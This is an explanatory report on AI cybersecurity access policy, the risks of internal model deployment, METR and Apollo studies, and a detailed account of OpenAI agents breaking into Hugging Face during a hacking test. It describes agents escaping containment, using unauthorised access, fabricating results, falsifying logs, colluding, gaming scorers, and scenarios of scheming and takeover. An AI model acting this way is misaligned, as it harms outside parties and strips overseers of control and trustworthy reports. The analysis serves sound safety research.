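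The main objection to withholding Mythos Preview is that it also kept the model from most defenders. Anthropic's first partners maintained widely used software, so fixing it could protect many others. But most companies, hospitals and local governments also have their own programs and networks, and the roughly 50 organisations with access cannot examine them all. Access was uneven even within the US government. Transformer noted that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos Preview in April, while the agency responsible for protecting civilian government networks reportedly had no access to it.

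OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) argued for much wider access. Protection depends on many groups besides software companies. Some find flaws, others detect attacks that use them, and network providers can block some of those attacks while their customers wait for a fix. A better model can speed up each of these jobs, but only if the people doing them can use it.

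OpenAI offers three levels of access. Ordinary users get GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. It might refuse to write an exploit for a published flaw but would help someone check whether their software has the flaw. Vetted defenders can have the model write the exploit so that they can test a repair in a controlled setting. A smaller group can use GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on a client's live systems. This version differs from ordinary GPT-5.5 mostly in refusing less often, and OpenAI did not design it to be much more capable.

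Wide access also lets defenders learn what AI-assisted attacks look like before criminals can carry them out with open-weight models. On this view, a company that waits for nearly perfect safeguards wastes part of a short period in which the best models are still under someone's control. The AI Security Institute likewise called the present a critical window for strengthening defences, and noted that defenders had already reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. But it did not conclude that companies should release those models to everyone.

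Many defenders would benefit more from basic precautions than from a better model. The weaknesses in the simulated network included old software and reused passwords, and the institute advised installing updates, controlling access and logging network activity, none of which requires Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5. The case for wide access to such models is stronger for people who look for unknown flaws, because the best models can find some that people and older tools have missed for decades.

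Attackers can also use a widely available model, and they usually need to find only one way in, while defenders have to protect every system. In the long run, defenders also have an advantage, because they can check their programs before releasing them and remove flaws that attackers would otherwise have found. Withholding a model is most useful before then, while AI can find old flaws quickly but people have not yet fixed them.

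By October 2026, Anthropic had moved closer to OpenAI's position on access for defenders. It replaced its single list of partners with three levels of access that qualifying security professionals can apply for, all of which include Claude Mythos 5.1. Vetting is a direct response to the 2025 espionage campaign, in which attackers told Claude they worked for a security firm. A company can reject many such claims by checking customers' identities, but it still has to detect real security workers with bad intentions and thieves using those workers' accounts. OpenAI therefore also requires stronger protection against stolen logins for its most permissive models.

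## Whether internal use is dangerous in itself, and METR's test of it

Withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public protected against misuse by customers, but not against what the model, or the people who worked with it, might do inside Anthropic. Many safety policies used to treat this internal danger as minor and focused on testing models before release.

Harris, Harris and Beall wrote *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (2023) at the company Gladstone AI with funding from the US State Department. In line with the older view, the survey ranks five stages in a model's development and use by the catastrophic risk each would carry if models became capable enough to pose one.

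| Stage | Risk | How weaponisation could happen | How people could lose control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Lowest | Someone steals the unfinished model | The model uses its training outputs to influence the world outside |
| Testing and internal deployment | Moderate | More people have access, so theft and leaks are more likely | The model persuades a tester to give it resources |
| Standard deployment | High | Users jailbreak the model, or train a cheaper one on its answers | Among so many requests, one is more likely to trigger dangerous behaviour |
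| Continuous deployment | Very high | A model with a memory can carry out longer plans for an attacker | It can also carry out longer plans of its own |
| Continuous learning | Highest | The model gets better at attacks while it runs | It learns about its surroundings and acts with the fewest constraints |

The first three rows still make sense for misuse, because a public model has far more users and some of them are malicious. For loss of control, the ranking depends on the assumption, reasonable in 2023, that internal use consists of people questioning a model in short sessions to find out what it can do.

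The last two rows describe how the model runs, not who can use it, and a company can run a model that way without releasing it. An agent that works on its developer's code for days and keeps notes as it goes fits the description of continuous deployment, even if no customer ever sees it. Harris and colleagues noticed that it takes little to turn a model into such an agent. Soon after GPT-4 came out, outside programmers built Auto-GPT, which gave the model a memory and let it pursue open-ended goals. Companies now use agents like this for much of their research, so by the survey's own reasoning, internal use in 2026 would rate well above "moderate".

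### Theft, insiders and misaligned agents

In January 2025, METR argued against relying on tests before release. Such tests suit products that mainly endanger their buyers, which is why manufacturers crash-test cars and check toys for choking hazards. A powerful AI system can harm people who have never used it, even before its release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later compared this to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people on the ground. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* quotes him and contrasts his aeroplane with a carmaker's private test track, where any damage stays on the track.

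METR described three ways an unreleased model could harm the public. Someone could steal the weights or the methods for making them. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons. Or the model itself could pursue goals nobody intended, and might then sabotage research, copy its weights to computers outside the company or recruit human supporters.

Testing a model before release does little to prevent theft, since a thief can steal the model whether or not it passes. If the testing takes place after months of internal use, it comes too late to stop employees from misusing the model during those months. It also cannot catch an agent misbehaving during training or while working inside the company.

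A company can stop customers from misusing a model by taking it off the market, and can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use, but someone can still steal the weights that training produced. METR therefore considered training, the stage at the bottom of Gladstone's ranking, much harder to reverse than either kind of use. The company could in principle delete the weights, but they are very expensive to make, and deleting them would not recover a copy that someone had already stolen.

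METR still thought testing before release was probably necessary. It wanted developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, and not to build one that their safeguards could not handle. At a minimum, it said, they should test a model before many employees use it. It also wanted developers to secure the weights, monitor internal use, protect whistleblowers and publish how they decide whether to go ahead. METR compared this to the rules for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, which require strong security long before anyone puts the work to use.

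METR conceded that keeping a model secret offers some protection against theft, because thieves are less likely to look for a model they have not heard of. But secrecy also lets a company expose the public to a risk without their knowledge or consent, and it prevents people from preparing. METR gave the example of an image generator without safeguards. If people know that it can make convincing photographs of anything, they can be more suspicious of photographs.

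In early 2025, the case that internal use is dangerous in itself was mostly an argument about what could happen. The closest precedent for theft was Meta's LLaMA, which the company gave only to selected academic researchers until someone leaked it in March 2023 and anyone could download it. The leak shows how hard it is to take back a model once it is out, but LLaMA was not especially dangerous, and Meta had already shared it outside the company.

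### Weaker safeguards and wider permissions

Three months after METR's post, Apollo's *AI Behind Closed Doors* gave a fuller account of why the same model might be more dangerous inside a company than outside it. Apollo admitted that much of it was speculative, because companies had published so little about how they used their own systems.

The first reason is that safeguards may be missing. Researchers often work with a "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests and so complies with everything. Companies do not sell these versions, but an employee could build an internal tool on one. Safeguards also tend to make a model less useful, so staff have a motive to do without them. The commercial reasons for caution are weaker too, because a company does not lose customers when a model embarrasses it in front of its own engineers. Apollo suspected that companies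 tested internal systems less thoroughly and would discover some dangerous abilities only when something went wrong.

Employees may also be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each request. Apollo mentions reports that the system prompt for Grok 3, a model from the AI company xAI, at one point included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemed to confirm these reports. An employee who can write a system prompt could just as easily instruct a model to always act in that employee's interest.

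The second reason is access to the company's own systems. *AI Behind Closed Doors* distinguishes permission to read, write and execute. An agent that reviews a company's code has to read it, and may learn from it how the company's security and oversight work. An agent that writes code may write most of the program that trains its successor. If it can also execute code, it can put that program into use without waiting for a person. In 2025, best practice was still for an engineer to approve the code first, but Apollo expected agents to write code faster than people could review it.

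Each permission makes the agent more useful, so a company racing its competitors has a reason to grant all of them, even though each one also makes the agent harder to oversee.

Companies can limit how many employees use a model, but Apollo found drawbacks in every arrangement. If the whole company has access, the users will include people with widely varying expertise, and perhaps contractors. Restricting the model to a few teams reduces the risk of leaks and careless use, but fewer colleagues can see what those teams are doing with it. If only the chief executive and a handful of others have access, almost nobody can hold them to account.

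Companies had already kept some models internal for a long time. OpenAI finished Voice Engine, its voice-imitation model, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024, partly to allow time for safety research. An Anthropic employee claimed that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, would presumably keep every earlier model to itself. Unreleased models were important by late 2026, when METR studied three that Anthropic had trained over the previous six months, as reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

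### How a company could lose control of its own researcher

*AI Behind Closed Doors* develops two scenarios from these conditions. In the first, a company uses an AI system to automate its research and loses control because progress becomes too fast to supervise, the system quietly gathers power, or both.

To illustrate the speed, Apollo assumes that better algorithms normally make training three times as efficient each year, so the same result takes a third of the computing power a year later. If an AI system raises the yearly improvement from three times to nine, efficiency grows by a factor of 9ᵗ in *t* years. That factor is 3 when *t* is one half, so a year of progress at the old rate takes six months.

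Apollo describes this as tripling the rate of progress, which is a little misleading. Efficiency improvements multiply, so a ninefold improvement is two successive threefold ones, and the research goes only twice as fast. AI 2027 uses similar words for a noticeably higher speed. Its multiplier of 3 would mean three threefold improvements in a year, or a factor of 27.

Even a twofold speed-up leaves people half as much time to examine each model before its successor takes over the work. The company has little reason to wait, because the newer model is better at research. The people in charge may fall behind even if they monitor each model reasonably well, and each model they fail to understand helps build the next. People outside the company would not notice the acceleration in its products, because the new models would stay inside.

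The other route to loss of control requires a misaligned system. Apollo relies here on instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that the same intermediate steps are useful for many different goals. For example, a mountaineer and a novelist both need money and time. An AI system with a long research project might benefit from more computing power and from not being switched off, whatever its final goal. If people would object to it pursuing these things, it would also benefit from scheming, which means pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically.

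In Apollo's example, a company tells a system to improve AI research. At first the system does so, cutting the cost of training to a third. The company is impressed and gives it harder work, more resources and more freedom. The system then runs into obstacles, such as an ethics review that delays an experiment or a researcher who wants to change its objective. It makes more progress when it quietly works around a rule or secures extra computing power, so training rewards these methods along with the progress. Over many rounds, the system starts to seek resources and avoid oversight habitually, and eventually it prioritizes both over research.

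By then it may control much of the company's computing power and help train its successors. It could hide copies of itself, weaken the monitoring or sabotage the safety research most likely to expose it. Millions of copies might be working across the company and its partners, so people who discovered the problem late could find it very hard to regain control.

For this scenario to happen, training has to reward the workarounds without anyone noticing, then the habit has to carry over to new situations, and then the system has to hide its aims from people who can inspect its work. The early steps are much easier to believe than the late ones, since rewarding an agent for a result without checking how it got there is an ordinary mistake. When Apollo published the scenario, the evidence for scheming came from controlled tests in which models schemed rather incompetently.

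### Concentration of power in a company that keeps control

In the second scenario, the AI system does what its operators want, and the operators are the danger. They run the company or work for it, so this is a different kind of misuse from the one that the two-stage picture includes in its public stage.

Apollo begins with an intelligence explosion that nobody outside the company can see. Governments can notice a large new data centre or an unusual order for chips. Apollo argues that these signs may be missing if a company gets most of its progress from better software, and that its AI could become far more capable before anyone else finds out.

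The company then has a workforce it can copy. AI workers need no rest and can't strike, so the company could compete in almost any industry with few human employees. Regulators move too slowly to keep up, and unions have little leverage over an employer that hardly needs people. The company may also acquire abilities that normally belong to states, such as sophisticated intelligence analysis and advanced cyberweapons, without being accountable to voters or bound by a constitution.

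From there, power could pass to the company without anybody planning it. A government might come to rely on the company's systems for its most important operations and strategic advice, until officials could no longer refuse what the company wanted. Or a small group could deliberately seize power, using AI systems for planning, persuasion and hacking instead of the many accomplices a coup normally needs. Apollo imagines an executive and some trusted researchers with unrestricted access to the next model, who might start with a harmless project and gradually turn it to their own ends.

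The secrecy is the weakest part of this scenario, because if progress needs many more chips, outsiders will see the company buying them. Researchers disagree about how far software can improve without more chips for experiments, as the debate over AI 2027 showed. The scenario also works best if one company is far ahead, because competitors with similar systems could resist it. In early 2026, the leading American companies were at most a couple of months apart. But competition offers less protection as research speeds up, because a two-month lead would matter much more if a year of progress fitted into a few weeks.

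The two scenarios also call for conflicting precautions. To prevent theft and careless use, a company would give its best model to as few people as possible, but a small group could then most easily abuse it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* therefore recommends combining tiered access with oversight. One body would decide on internal deployments, another would supervise them from day to day, and selected government agencies would receive information about the systems' capabilities. Apollo also wanted companies to test for scheming before internal use and to agree on emergency plans with governments.

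### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's and Apollo's 2025 arguments both lacked information about what companies did internally. A year later, METR was able to examine internal use, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering). The companies also shared unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which unpublished facts could be made public, and then wrote the public report.

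METR assessed whole companies instead of one model at a time, and designed the exercise to be repeatable at intervals. An assessment tied to a release would miss a model that a company uses internally for months before releasing it, or never releases.

METR examined whether internal agents could start a rogue deployment, its term for a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent might launch extra copies of itself on the company's computers and leave them working after its task had ended. METR structured the test like a criminal investigation, asking whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity.

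**Means.** According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents were already doing significant engineering work at these companies. They could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that their progress was easy to check. In one test, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code.

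METR used six such benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The agents did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent's actions. This matters because an agent could set up a rogue deployment largely through engineering, but would have to outwit the people trying to find it to keep it running.

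**Motive.** METR recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the agents broke out of closed test environments, gave themselves unauthorised permissions, made up results and tried to cover their tracks. METR rated the incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and by what it did to avoid detection.

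Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* describes two of the cases. In one, an internal OpenAI model was required to use particular software for a task, but it used another method and added code that erased the evidence. In the other, an Anthropic agent exploited a loophole to complete an assignment, although the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

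The 44 incidents came from published system cards, private reports by the companies and cheating in METR's own tests. They don't show how often agents misbehave, because nobody counted the tasks that went normally and some companies may look harder for problems than others. They are evidence against a common objection to misalignment research, that the bad behaviour appears only in contrived experiments. METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits.

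But they did this to finish the task, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The incidents resemble the beginning of Apollo's story, in which a system works around a rule because the rule is in its way, but not the later part, in which it wants power for its own sake.

In July, Reuters reported a case closer to the later part. An internal OpenAI model had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's constraints. One report of notes with an uncertain purpose is weak evidence of a lasting aim, but METR had not found this kind of behaviour outside artificial scenarios in the spring.

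An agent does not need to want power to start a rogue deployment. An agent that routinely ignores limits might take extra computing power if that would help with a hard task. METR could therefore find a plausible motive without claiming that any agent had long-term ambitions.

**Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it had gaps.

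METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation by the company, and no rogue deployment would have survived if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

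METR said only "plausibly", gave no probability, and did not report that a rogue deployment had taken place. The reassuring half of its conclusion assumes that the company is actively investigating or attempting an urgent shutdown. A company would do either only after someone suspected a problem, so the finding is less reassuring about a small deployment that nobody is looking for. The harm such a deployment could do depends mostly on what it can reach before someone notices.

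The result fits the two-stage picture poorly. Misaligned behaviour was common in internal systems well before any of them could automate research, so the second stage's threat appeared early. But in the spring of 2026 it was still weak enough that a company could stop it by acting. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a victim outside the company, during internal testing.

### What the companies could keep out

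METR was unusually open about the conditions of its access. Any company could leave the exercise before approving the use of its unpublished information, and METR would not have told the public that it had left. All four companies named in the report stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company took part and left because it disliked the findings.

Companies could also remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR noted a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Readers can therefore trust that METR did not consider the unnoted removals decisive, but they cannot check that judgement.

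A less obvious limit is that METR can't do this work without the companies' cooperation. It admitted that this affected the design of the exercise and its decisions along the way. It did not contest every redaction it could have. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main finding. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

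These compromises probably affect the details more than the main conclusion. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response. The conclusion is also unflattering, since it amounts to saying that agents at leading AI companies might have been able to run for a while without anyone knowing. The lack of findings about individual companies is a bigger loss, because an average over four companies is little help in judging whether the worst of them is safe.

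METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second assessment of the four companies seems to have appeared by early November. By then METR had published two narrower pieces of work on Anthropic, each with its own limits.

The first, in October, was a review of the section on misalignment in Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who check only a company's written argument can find flaws in the reasoning but can't discover an incident that the company left out.

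For the second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had much deeper access to study the speed of research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Access and openness seem to trade off, because the more an evaluator sees of how a company builds its models, the more of it the company will regard as a trade secret.

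### Evaluators inside the companies

After the attack on Hugging Face, METR called for companies to log incidents of misbehaviour and to have independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. A list like that of the 44 incidents records what agents did, but often not why they did it. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to find out whether several agents colluded, whether an agent would have gone further in other circumstances, and which features of the agent's training produced the behaviour. To do this, they would need to run the models and examine the training data.

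That would require closer access than METR had in the spring. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training and talk to staff. Such access would suit internal systems much better than a test before release.

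Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would use their own money, but it has acknowledged that there are no settled standards for access, reporting or funding. A company that chooses its evaluator, pays it and controls what it may publish keeps most of the advantages that METR's four participants had in the spring.

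### Legal duties on internal use

The companies' safety policies were the clearest case of precautions tied to release. In 2025, METR cited OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as examples, because both focused on making sure a model was safe before its public release.

The law is less clear, because much depends on what "deploy" means. If it means offering a model to customers, a company can use a dangerous model internally without triggering any duty. Apollo examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts from the United States and the European Union. It found that in most of them "deploy" could be read more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly included internal use. The broader reading is not settled, though, and a company's lawyers would presumably argue for the narrower one.

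The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was still in draft when Apollo wrote. The third draft treated a model's ability to do AI research as a potential source of systemic risk, meaning risk large enough to affect society as a whole. It also included commitments to protect unreleased weights, including against insiders. Both provisions concern dangers that exist before a model is released.

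Three American states have laws that mention internal use explicitly. California's SB 53 was the only one in force in July 2026. It requires developers of the most advanced models to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. Before they release a model or use it extensively inside the company, they must also review whether their precautions are adequate. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, has nearly identical wording on this point.

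SB 53 also requires the largest developers to report every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, on the risks of using their models internally. The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services, where a single science adviser reviews them. An earlier version of the bill would have made them public, but lawmakers dropped that provision after companies objected. Transformer points out that even if a report revealed something alarming, neither the adviser nor the governor could use the law to make the company stop.

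These laws govern what companies disclose and let them choose their own precautions. Thomas Woodside, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, complained that they set no minimum standard of quality. Illinois goes somewhat further with SB 315, which will require outside audits from January 2028. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety plan, but not whether the plan is any good. New York's financial regulator will be able to issue more detailed rules, which could make the RAISE Act's requirements stricter than those in its text.

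Duties to report incidents are narrower still. Mackenzie Arnold, quoted in Transformer, noted that even the attack on Hugging Face seemingly would not have been a reportable incident under any of the three laws.

What happens after an incident therefore depends largely on the company. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn an unreleased model from internal use. Among other things, the model had ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub. No law required OpenAI to withdraw it. The company recorded the misbehaviour, improved its safeguards and then resumed using the model internally. One OpenAI employee saw the withdrawal as a good sign for safety, because the company had given up a popular tool even though doing so hindered its own research somewhat.

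This counts in OpenAI's favour and shows that a developer can act on misalignment in a system that only its staff use. But OpenAI did not tell the public until at least ten weeks after the incident. In the meantime, it celebrated the same model's achievements in mathematics without mentioning the problem.

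## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

On 21 July 2026, a day after disclosing that it had withdrawn a model from internal use, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability, and nobody had told them to attack another company. In its technical report, OpenAI called this the first known case of a group of AI agents carrying out an attack without authorisation.

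### The test and the warning signs

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task gives an agent a target program and one specified vulnerability. The agent must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that the attack worked. OpenAI runs tests like this to find out which safeguards a model will need. To measure the models' full ability, it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests and left out several other protections that customers' versions have.

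According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI had trained it to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. A few employees also used it for research.

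OpenAI meant each agent in the test to work alone and without the internet, but agents had already got around similar restrictions during training. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the behaviour to May, when agents began leaving one another notes on an internal service they shared. In the first note, an agent asked whether any other agent had a file that it needed for its task but could not reach. Later that month, agents found a way to reach the internet through the same service and used the notes to tell others how.

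An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the service as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic overloaded the service until it stopped working. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage did not realise how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them should have led to an earlier response.

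### The attack and its discovery

On 8 July, an agent set up a new message board and asked for help with a task it had worked on for hours. The task turned out to be impossible because the vulnerability the agent had to use could not reveal the flag. Within three hours, 53 agents were posting. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. Early the next morning, the same agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal private data. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join, and about 700 eventually took part. A few coordinated the attack by giving the others separate parts of it. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories, along with credentials and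 some internal data. In its own analysis, Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, The Decoder reported.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents ended their runs, but does not know what. No one is known to have tried to stop the attack before then. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, when most of them had already gone.

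On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI discovered its part in the attack because its agents had also been breaking into its own research systems. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation, and the next day investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack. By then, nine days had passed since the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers.

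### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI. They had the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. The motives METR describes are the reasons the agents gave in these records.

Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym within four hours. They had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce the right one without attacking the target program or using Hugging Face.

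But some agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so a correct flag would count only if they appeared to have used the specified vulnerability. The agents began several joint projects to fool the scorer. Some tried to replace their target programs with easier ones, while others tried to alter the records of their own actions or tamper with the grading. They turned to Hugging Face hoping to find records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked.

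OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check. The agents could have submitted the flags they already had and received full marks, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' work. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and the solutions or records were for about 30%. These figures are rough because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully and the two motives often overlapped.

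OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on agents trying to cheat by finding answers online. Its accompanying post is closer to METR's view, acknowledging that most agents already had the correct flag and that many kept going because of a check they imagined. The motive affects how worrying the attack was, because an agent that copies an answer is avoiding the work, whereas one that studies the scorer is learning how to deceive its evaluators.

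METR and OpenAI also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it reviewed, in which an agent ran one command but made it look as if it had run another. All of these were small and obvious tests, and METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler cases. Both investigations found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. But people use the same kind of records to find out what an agent has done, so a method developed to deceive a scorer could also mislead an investigator.

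### How the agents influenced one another

Many of the agents' experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task. For example, an agent might deliberately crash its target program to see whether an easier version would replace it. If none did, the agent could not get the original back. Coordinators looked for agents that had nearly used up their computing budgets and pressed them to volunteer. They told one reluctant agent that its own score was already spoiled and that the result could save hundreds of others. Its chain of thought suggests that it agreed.

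The group also made some agents less reluctant to exceed their instructions. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its instructions covered only the test target. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. OpenAI thinks such cooperation came from training agents to work together on a shared task without teaching them to distrust instructions from agents they had no reason to obey.

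A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Other objections were odd. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be social engineering, or manipulating a person to get into a system, even as the attack on Hugging Face's servers continued. The objections did little to restrain the group, as more than 90% of the agents already active on the board joined the attack.

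The investigators had so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of it, although that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. METR saw no sign that the model was lying but was not confident it would have noticed. The investigators also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The findings are therefore much stronger evidence of what the agents did in July than of what they might do next.

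### What kind of threat it was

No person directed the attack, so it was not misuse. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack a target program, and its instructions allowed only one method. But Hugging Face could not easily tell the attack from a criminal one.

The mildest explanation is that the agents were cheating on a test. AI researchers call it "reward hacking" when a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward, and have known about the problem for years. In one early example, an agent playing a boat-racing game kept circling to hit the same targets and never finished the race. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, took a similar view of the July attack. He told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

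The transcripts make it hard to believe Fortune's suggestion that the models might not have regarded what they were doing as cheating. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one noted that the user had authorised it to attack only the target server. METR found no agent in the sample it checked that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. Even if the attack is called cheating, it was misalignment and not a mistake in the terms Shah and colleagues use, because the agents knew they were exceeding their instructions.

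Cheating explains the start of the attack better than its growth. Of the 100 agents whose reasons METR classified, 66 were interested in credentials or shared infrastructure more generally, and some joined without a clear idea of how the attack would help them. This is a modest example of the instrumental convergence in Apollo's scenario, in which a system seeks resources because they are useful for many purposes. But the motives METR listed were mostly about the test and the other agents taking it, and METR did not report that the agents had planned to gain lasting power.

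There is also a strong case for calling the incident a containment failure. OpenAI had invested heavily in AI monitors that read models' chains of thought, but had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. When it repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get, it found that the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold.

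These are OpenAI's own results, and the second is less reassuring than it sounds because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Even a reduction of that size might have left a few willing to attack, and in July one agent's discovery was enough to bring in hundreds of others. Poor containment explains how the agents were able to reach Hugging Face, but not why they attacked it.

Whether people lost control depends on how much weight the definition gives to stopping the agents. The agents clearly acted outside human direction, but Hugging Face shut them out, and OpenAI began stopping the tests soon after its alert on 19 July. Because people had a clear path to regaining control, the incident falls well short of the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but it fits what Pistillo and colleagues call a bounded loss of control.

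OpenAI could have ended the tests at any time between 8 and 19 July, but did not because nobody there knew what the agents were doing. On 29 July, six days after the company believed it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, it found another version still running.

The attack is best described as misalignment that began as cheating and became a limited loss of control because containment was poor. It fits METR's spring finding that agents were much better at engineering than at stealth or strategic judgement. In July, the agents broke into a well-defended company to get past a check that did not exist, and their conspicuous traffic had already disabled a server.

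OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" about loss of control. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, agreed and added that it might be the last such warning people get. That is speculative, but there is reason to worry because more capable agents that tried to avoid human attention could do the same damage and leave much less evidence. The agents in this incident made little effort to hide from people because they were concentrating on an automated scorer.

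### Which stage the models were in

The main model in the attack was internal and the threat was misalignment, as in the two-stage picture. But internal systems are usually considered dangerous because they have privileged access to their developer's research, and that explanation does not apply here. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test in an environment that was supposed to give them less access than an ordinary customer's agent has. A model's involvement in automating AI research is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it can cause this kind of harm.

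The attack also confirmed METR's warning that an unreleased model can harm people who have never used it. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested the research model, yet it suffered much of the damage.

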